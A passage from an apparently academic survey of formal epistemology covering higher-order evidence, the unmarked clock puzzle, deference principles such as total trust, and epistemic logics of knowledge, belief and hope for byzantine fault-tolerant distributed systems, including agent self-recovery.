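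Titelbaum compares this with certainty about logic, which he thinks we cannot simply remove from a theory of rationality. Suppose an agent knows that Socrates is human, and we allow it to have credence 0.9 in "if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal". It may then have credence 0.8 that all humans are mortal and only 0.7 that Socrates is. If we allow doubt about a logical truth, we also give up a rule about what the agent may infer.

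Suppose Anton and Ana, two equally capable people with the same evidence, reach opposite conclusions, and only Anton has weighed the evidence correctly. Titelbaum concludes from his thesis that Anton should not become less confident when he discovers the disagreement, whereas most philosophers think that both of them should.

Ana also thinks she has weighed the evidence correctly, so if she follows the advice "keep your conclusion if you reasoned correctly", she will keep her mistake. Titelbaum can reply that he is evaluating states of mind, not giving instructions, and that Anton's state may well be better than Ana's. But this does not help the pilot, who has to decide where to land without knowing whether she reasoned correctly. Titelbaum's thesis describes the attitudes of an agent that has made no mistake, while Christensen and Roush consider what an agent should do if it can't tell whether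 it has made one.

### The unmarked clock

An agent might also be unsure what is rational because it is unsure what its evidence is. Timothy Williamson devised an example of this, and Christensen and Elga adapted it. An unmarked clock has a minute hand that moves in one-minute jumps. A viewer across the room can see roughly where the hand is, but cannot distinguish neighbouring positions.

Suppose that, wherever the hand is, a rational viewer divides her credence equally between its true position and the two neighbouring positions. The hand is at 20, so she divides her credence between 19, 20 and 21. Let A be the claim that the hand is at 19, 20 or 21.

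| True position | Positions a rational viewer leaves open | Ideal credence in A | Is A true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17, 18, 19 | 1/3 | No |
| 19 | 18, 19, 20 | 2/3 | Yes |
| 20 | 19, 20, 21 | 1 | Yes |
| 21 | 20, 21, 22 | 2/3 | Yes |
| 22 | 21, 22, 23 | 1/3 | No |

A version of Reflection for ideal credences, which Christensen and Elga call Rational Reflection, requires that

P(A, given that the ideal credence in A is *r*) = *r*

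But the ideal credence in A is 2/3 only when the hand is at 19 or 21, and A is true at both. Anyone who knows the table should therefore be certain of A conditional on the ideal credence in A being 2/3, so Rational Reflection fails.

The viewer's opinion of her own confidence is also peculiar. She is certain of A, but she has credence 2/3 that the ideal credence in A is only 2/3. So she thinks her confidence in A is definitely not too low and probably too high, which sounds like Brayden's reason for lowering his credence.

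She has no false beliefs about the clock and has drawn the right conclusions from what she sees. Reflection fails because her possible pieces of evidence overlap, so they do not form the partition that Briggs's proof requires. What she sees at 19 leaves open 18, 19 and 20, and what she sees at 20 leaves open 19, 20 and 21.

### Elga's revised principle

Elga shows that the problem extends beyond clocks. Suppose an agent thinks Q might be the ideal set of credences. Given that Q is ideal, she is certain that Q is ideal. By Rational Reflection, Q must then also give credence 1 to the claim that Q is ideal. The same holds for every set of credences she thinks might be ideal, so she must be certain that rationality requires certainty about what is rational. A rational pilot who has just received a credible warning about low oxygen would then have to be sure that her reasoning is perfect.

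His solution is to change the right-hand side. If Q is any set of credences that might be ideal, then

P(A, given that Q is ideal) = Q(A, given that Q is ideal)

The reason for the change is that an expert may not know that she is the expert. When you suppose that she is, you have information she lacks, so you should adopt the credences she would have if she had it too.

The viewer's credences in the clock case satisfy this principle. Let Q be the ideal credences when the hand is at 19, which are 1/3 each for 18, 19 and 20. Q gives A a credence of 2/3. But Q is ideal only if the hand is at 19, and given that, both Q and the viewer give A a credence of 1. The two sides of the principle also agree for 20 and 21, so the viewer can keep her credences.

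Elga also explains why the viewer's attitude sounds irrational. He compares her with Pangloss, who is 99% sure that the next round of peace talks will succeed but thinks that this credence is probably overconfident and certainly not underconfident. If Pangloss learned that the rational credence was 66%, that would not be evidence that the talks will succeed, so he should lower his credence. But if the viewer learned that the ideal credence in A is 2/3, she would have proof that A is true.

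### Total trust

Elga's principle rules out too little. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an expert who always favours the false one of two possibilities, *a* and *b*. If *a* is true, she has credence 0.2 in *a*, and if *b* is true, she has credence 0.2 in *b*. Nobody should let this expert bet on their behalf. Yet someone who divides their credence equally between *a* and *b* satisfies Elga's principle, because the expert would be certain of the truth if she learned her own credences.

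They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert's credences make any decision for you. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called total trust. For any quantity X and any number *t*:

Given that the expert's estimate of X is at least *t*, your estimate of X is at least *t*.

The quantity can be anything from tomorrow's temperature to the profit on a bet. For a single claim, the condition is that your credence in the claim, given that the expert's credence in it is at least *t*, is also at least *t*. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors has roughly this form, with the inductor's own later credences in place of the expert's.

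Trusting an expert about every claim, even when that trust extends to conditional credences, does not guarantee trusting the expert about bets. Dorst and colleagues found an example in which a person assigns credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three possibilities. She trusts the expert about every claim, but is offered a bet that would win her $29 in the first case, lose her $3 in the second and $13 in the third. By her own credences she expects to lose 26 cents, while the expert would recommend the bet under every set of credences the expert might have.

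An agent can have total trust in an expert who is uncertain of her own expertise. Suppose the ideal credence in "I am sober" is 1 for a sober driver, who can tell that she is sober, and 1/2 for a drunk driver, who can't tell whether she is drunk. A drunk driver with credence 1/2 does not know which credence is ideal. She violates Rational Reflection, because if she learned that the ideal credence was 1/2, she would be certain that she was drunk. But she has total trust in the ideal credences, whatever they are. If she is sober, they are right, and if she is drunk, they are the same as her own, so she never expects to do worse by using them.

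The driver lacks negative introspection, because when she is drunk she cannot tell that certainty would be unjustified. Total trust does require a form of *positive* introspection: anyone certain of a claim must also be certain that certainty is ideal. Suppose you are certain of A but think the ideal credence might be 2/3 or less. Total trust also requires that, given that the ideal credence is at most 2/3, yours is at most 2/3. But because you are certain of A, you remain certain given anything you consider possible, which violates this requirement.

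The clock example violates this requirement. The viewer at 20 is certain of A but thinks that the ideal credence in A is probably only 2/3. Suppose she is offered a bet that wins $3 if A is false and loses $1 if A is true. At 19 or 21, the ideal credence that A is false is 1/3, so someone using the ideal credences would expect to gain 33 cents on average and would accept the bet. The viewer would rather use her own credences, because she is certain that A is true and so thinks that using the ideal ones would give her a 2/3 chance of losing $1 and no chance of winning anything.

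Anyone who thinks that a rational person must totally trust the ideal credences therefore has to deny that the viewer's credences are ideal. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, also objects to the example, arguing that ideal agents make only random errors, never systematic ones. The clock seems to involve a systematic error, since an ideal credence of 2/3 in A is always too low.

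To correct the error, however, the viewer would have to know which credence is ideal, and that depends on where the hand is. If she knew what her credences were and that they were ideal, she could infer from her certainty of A that the hand is at 20, the only position where certainty is ideal. The puzzle therefore arises only if the viewer is unsure of her own credences or unsure that they are rational. The example applies well to real people, who are usually unsure of both, but less well to an ideal agent with perfect introspection and justified confidence in its own rationality.

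## Agents that may be faulty: epistemic logic for unreliable distributed systems

The viewer of the unmarked clock has imprecise but correct evidence, whereas a computer in a network may have evidence that is false. Many systems consist of several computers that coordinate only by sending each other messages, and any of the computers may break down. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the worst kind of breakdown with a story about Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors. Computer scientists have since called an agent "byzantine" if it may do anything, including ignore its instructions, send its neighbours false messages or keep a false record of its own past.

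Suppose several computers control a railway crossing. Computer A raises the barrier after a train has passed, and the others watch the track and send A messages. A *run* is a complete history of the system, and each computer has its own log of what it has done and observed. In the usual analysis, A knows φ if φ is true in every possible run that would give A the log it has now. This is the partition model of knowledge, with one cell for each possible log.

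Earlier, K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra used this definition to show that an agent can learn of an event elsewhere only through a chain of delivered messages that starts where the event happened. Results like theirs assume that agents follow their instructions and that their logs are correct. In *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues dropped both assumptions.

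### Two records of the same events

Their framework has two kinds of history. The environment, which represents the physical world, keeps a faithful record of everything that happens, while each agent has only its log. In every round, the environment may make an agent faulty in several ways:

- The agent records an event that did not happen. For example, A logs a message that nobody sent.
- The agent does one thing and records another. A raises the barrier, but its log shows that it kept the barrier down.
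- The agent records an action and does nothing.
- A fault occurs that leaves no trace in the log.

Kuznets and colleagues attribute every fault to the environment, even when an agent is malicious, because a traitor who pretends to follow orders looks the same from outside as a machine that fails to follow them. They also let at most *f* agents become faulty in one run.

The definition of knowledge stays the same, so knowledge still obeys all the laws of S5. The actual run is always one of the runs that produce the agent's actual log, so whatever the agent knows is true, even if the agent is faulty. Only the amount it can know changes.

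### Brains in vats

Philosophers have long asked how you can tell that you are not a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding you false experiences. In this framework an agent cannot tell. Take any run and any moment *t*, and build a second run as follows:

1. Start all agents in the same states as in the original run.
2. Whenever A's log in the original run gains an entry, make A record the same entry in the new run, but as a fake. If A logged a message, nobody sends it. If A logged an action, A does nothing.
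3. Let all the other agents do nothing until *t*.
4. If A's log has no entries, add a fault that leaves no trace, so that A is faulty in this case too.

A's log starts out the same in both runs and gains the same entries, so it is still the same at *t*. The second run also obeys the rules of the system. It contains no genuine deliveries, so no message arrives without a sender, and only one agent is faulty. Since A might be in the second run, it does not know that it is working correctly.

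*The Persistence of False Memory* (2020) states the conditions for this argument: the rules must permit at least one faulty agent, and the environment must be able to replace A's real experiences with any fake ones and to make the other agents skip a round. The argument does not cover an agent that can only crash or lose messages, because such an agent never records anything false.

Under these conditions, A cannot know that any event in its log happened, since none did in the second run. It also cannot know that another agent is faulty, because all the others work correctly in that run. If the rules allow two faulty agents, a variant of the construction makes B faulty as well, so A cannot know that B works correctly either. A does know what its log contains and whatever is true in every possible run, such as the limit on the number of faults.

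By the definition of knowledge, an agent knows that it is faulty exactly when no run in which it works correctly could have produced its log. A faulty agent therefore never finds out if its log remains consistent with working correctly. Suppose A is instructed to raise the barrier only after receiving a message from B, and its log records that it raised the barrier but no earlier message from B. Either A broke its instructions or its log is wrong, and both are faults. If at most one agent can be faulty, A can also conclude that all the others work correctly.

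The first version of the result applied to agents without clocks, which can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one. *The Persistence of False Memory* shows that the brain-in-a-vat scenario remains possible even if all agents act in step and have perfectly synchronised clocks. An agent can use a clock to detect a missing message only if it can trust its record of which messages arrived.

### Belief as knowledge with a condition

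According to a principle due to Yoram Moses, an agent that may take an action only when φ is true must know φ before taking it. If A had to know that the train has passed, it would never raise the barrier.

Moses and Shoham (1993), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, had already proposed a weaker attitude. Philosophers often define knowledge as belief that meets further conditions. Moses and Shoham instead define belief in terms of knowledge, as knowledge relative to an assumption, and give several versions of the definition. For agents that may be faulty, the assumption is that the agent is working correctly. If *c* is short for "I am working correctly", then

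Bφ means K(*c*→φ)

A therefore believes that the train has passed if it knows that either the train has passed or A itself is faulty. This is a sensible basis for action because the belief is true whenever A works correctly. If A is faulty, it may do anything, so the designer cannot rely on it whatever rule it has.

A model with two states shows how belief and knowledge differ. In the first state, A works correctly and the train has passed. In the second, A is faulty, its log contains a fake message, and the train is still coming. A's log is the same in both states, so A cannot tell them apart. Let p be "the train has passed".

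| Sentence | A works correctly | A is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| p | True | False |
| Kp | False | False |
| Bp | True | True |
| B*c* (A believes that it works correctly) | True | True |
| K*c* (A knows that it works correctly) | False | False |
| B(Bp→p) (A believes that it is right about p) | True | True |
| K(Bp→p) (A knows that it is right about p) | False | False |

K(Bp→p) is false because in the second state A believes p and p is false. B(Bp→p) is true because it requires only that Bp→p hold wherever A works correctly, and it does hold there.

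For every sentence φ, not only p, the agent believes that if it believes φ, then φ is true. Suppose that *c* and Bφ are both true. Bφ means K(*c*→φ), and whatever the agent knows is true, so *c*→φ is true. Since *c* is true, φ is too. This proves *c*→(Bφ→φ) from the laws alone, so by necessitation the agent knows it, which is what B(Bφ→φ) means.

So these agents, like those of KD45, are conceited in Smullyan's sense, and their belief has both positive and negative introspection. But their conceit is milder because they have a second attitude, knowledge, in which they can recognise the risk of error. In the two-state model, A knows that it does not know that it is working correctly. It believes "I am working correctly, but I do not know that I am", which is a reasonable belief for a machine to have about itself.

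Unlike belief in KD45, belief in this sense need not be consistent. An agent that knows it is faulty knows that *c* is false, so it knows *c*→φ for every φ and believes everything. Conversely, an agent that believes a contradiction knows that *c* implies something false, so it knows that it is faulty. This use of "belief" is odd, since discovering its own fault ought to make an agent more cautious. But the agent can at least recognise the problem, because it knows what it believes.

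### Hope

Messages from other agents need a further notion. If B sends A the message "the train has passed", A cannot infer that B believes it, because B may be faulty and send things it doesn't believe. As *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) explains, A can infer only that *if* B works correctly, B believes it. This conditional defines an attitude of B's called hope:

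Hφ means *c*→Bφ

For an agent that works correctly, hope and belief are the same. A faulty agent "hopes" every sentence, because hope requires belief only if the agent works correctly. The name is a little misleading, since hope describes what we may conclude from an agent's messages, not what the agent wishes for.

We can use the hope modality to explain how many witnesses A needs. Suppose at most two agents can be faulty, and A has logged the message "the train has passed" from each of B, C and D.

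1. If A works correctly, its log is right, so all three really sent the message.
2. At most two of them are faulty, so at least one works correctly.
3. That one sends only what it believes, and its beliefs are true.
4. So if A works correctly, the train has passed.

A can follow this argument whether or not it is faulty, so it knows the conditional in line 4. This means that it believes the train has passed. With only two messages, both senders might be lying. In general, an agent needs at least *f*+1 direct confirmations.

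Information that travels through intermediaries is harder to check, because one faulty agent can invent the whole chain behind it. Kuznets and colleagues prove that a correctly working agent A can believe an event happened elsewhere only if a chain of messages links the event to A, and every agent on the chain was still working correctly when it passed the message on. The proof constructs another run, as the brain-in-a-vat argument does. If there is no such chain, we can remove the event and silence every agent whose messages reach A only through faulty agents. The faulty agents send A the same messages as before, but now they make them up. In the new run, A still works correctly and has the same log, but the event never happened.

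A reliable chain is necessary but not sufficient, because agent A does not know which agents are faulty. It has to allow for every combination of faulty agents that fits its log, and the reliable chain may differ between combinations.

According to *Communication Modalities* (2024), Moses and Shoham's axioms for belief and the first axioms for hope lacked a property that logicians expect: a law remains a law when a plain sentence in it is replaced with any other sentence. For example, "I believe that I am working correctly" is a law for these agents, but it stops being one if "I am working correctly" is replaced with "it is raining". Later axioms avoid *c*, the sentence saying that the agent is working correctly, by expressing correctness using hope alone. An agent hopes a contradiction exactly when it is faulty, so *c* is equivalent to ¬H⊥.

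Hope also matters for coordination. *Agents' Knowledge and Its Limits in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Fruzsa, 2024) studies the Firing Rebels with Relay problem, in which all correct agents must eventually fire if any correct agent does, and may fire only if at least one correct agent has observed a starting signal. When agents can only crash or lose messages, such agreement depends on forms of common knowledge. When agents can be byzantine, knowledge is mostly unattainable, and Fruzsa finds that every solution depends on a group version of hope that the agents reach over time.

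### If the agents could refer to their own sentences

These logics treat knowledge, belief and hope as operators, and their languages contain no self-referential sentences. Although the logics allow for malfunction, adding a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence" would still make them inconsistent by Montague's theorem, because knowledge obeys accuracy and necessitation.

For belief, let G be equivalent to ¬BG. These agents have closure, positive introspection and self-attributed accuracy, so by Thomason's result they believe every sentence. This would make an ordinary believer inconsistent, but here it means that the agent knows it is faulty. The proof uses only laws of the logic, so it holds for every agent at every moment, and since knowledge is accurate, every agent is always faulty. This does not produce a contradiction, because an agent that is always faulty believes every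 sentence, including G, which makes G false. But a theory in which no agent ever works is useless to a designer, and adding the assumption that the agent sometimes works makes the theory inconsistent.

A designer who also wants self-reference therefore needs a remedy for the knower paradox, such as restricting which sentences the axioms cover.

### Repairing one's own assumptions

An agent in this framework can doubt its log but not the list of possible runs, which reflects the rules of the system and the limit on the number of faults. The designer supplies this list and may make mistakes in it. If the actual run is not on the list, even the agent's "knowledge" may be false. An engineer would normally find the mistake, correct the design and restart the system, but this becomes too expensive in large systems.

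Cignarale and Kuznets (2023), in *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery*, propose that agents do the repair themselves. They model belief with arrows between worlds and do not require the agent to consider the actual world possible. The agent reasons normally until its observations conflict with its assumptions. It then considers no world possible, so it believes everything and cannot act sensibly. For example, if it is instructed to do one thing when φ is true and another when φ is false, it has to do both.

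To recover, the agent builds two models. A *trial model* represents how things might be, and a *backup model* represents how the other agents see them. The agent also matches worlds in the two models that agree on the plain facts. Every possibility it attributes to the others must also appear in its trial model, but the others may overlook some of the possibilities there. The agent is therefore like a designer who understands the system better than the agents inside it.

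Cignarale and Kuznets illustrate the method with the muddy children puzzle. Three children, whom we can call Anna, Ben and Cleo, have been playing outside. Each can see whether the others' foreheads are muddy but cannot see their own. They play every day and have come to assume that at least two of them always get muddy. Today only Anna is muddy.

1. Anna sees two clean faces, which her assumption rules out, so her beliefs become inconsistent.
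2. Ben sees that only Anna is muddy among the others and concludes that he must be the second muddy child. Cleo concludes the same about herself. Both are wrong, but neither notices.
3. Anna replaces her assumption with "at least one of us is muddy". Her trial model has seven worlds, and the only one that fits what she sees is the one where she alone is muddy. For her backup model she keeps the old four worlds, because the others have no reason to change their minds.
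4. Their father asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward, and all three do. Anna expected this.
5. Ben did not. He thought that he and Anna were muddy, in which case Cleo would see two muddy faces and be unable to tell about her own. His beliefs are now inconsistent, and so are Cleo's, for the same reason.
6. Both revise their assumptions as Anna did. Ben now considers two worlds possible, one where only Anna is muddy and one where he is too. The second does not explain why Cleo stepped forward, so he rejects it. Cleo reasons in the same way.

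All three now correctly believe that only Anna is muddy. But each also believes that the other two have inconsistent beliefs, because none of them can see that the others have recovered.

Cignarale and Kuznets prove that an update of this kind leaves the plain facts and the other agents' beliefs unchanged, preserves introspection and makes the agent's own beliefs consistent. The consistency result is modest, because the definition requires the agent to choose at least one possible world, and the agent may have to choose again when it takes the surprising event into account. In another of their examples, two people receive consecutive natural numbers, the first 1 and the second 2. The first person, who doesn't count 0 as a natural number, announces that he knows the other's number. The second, who does count 0, is baffled until she guesses that he doesn't. If she guessed instead that he also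 counts negative numbers, his announcement would still make no sense, and she would have to guess again.

A worse problem is that an update can succeed and still be wrong. Suppose none of the three children is muddy. Each sees two clean faces, changes the assumption to "at least one of us is muddy" and concludes that their own face is muddy. Each also expects the other two to step forward by mistake. All three step forward, as everyone expected, so nobody has a reason to reconsider. Their beliefs are consistent and fit everything they have observed, but all three are wrong about their own faces.

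Cignarale and Kuznets acknowledge that finding the right update is partly luck, since a contradiction doesn't reveal which assumption caused it. They suggest that designers give agents a list of alternative models to try in turn. This makes the search practical, but the agent then depends on the designer having thought of the right alternative. In the last example, the children needed to consider that nobody might be muddy.

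*A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) deals with faulty agents rather than faulty assumptions. It takes knowledge and hope as basic, defines belief from them, and adds operations that change whether an agent is faulty. An agent is correct (*c*) exactly when ¬H⊥ holds, so repairing it means changing its hope arrows. A faulty agent has no hope arrows from the actual world, and a repair adds at least one from that world to itself. If the agent can still be a brain in a vat, it cannot learn from its log that someone has repaired it, because the entry recording the repair might also be fake.
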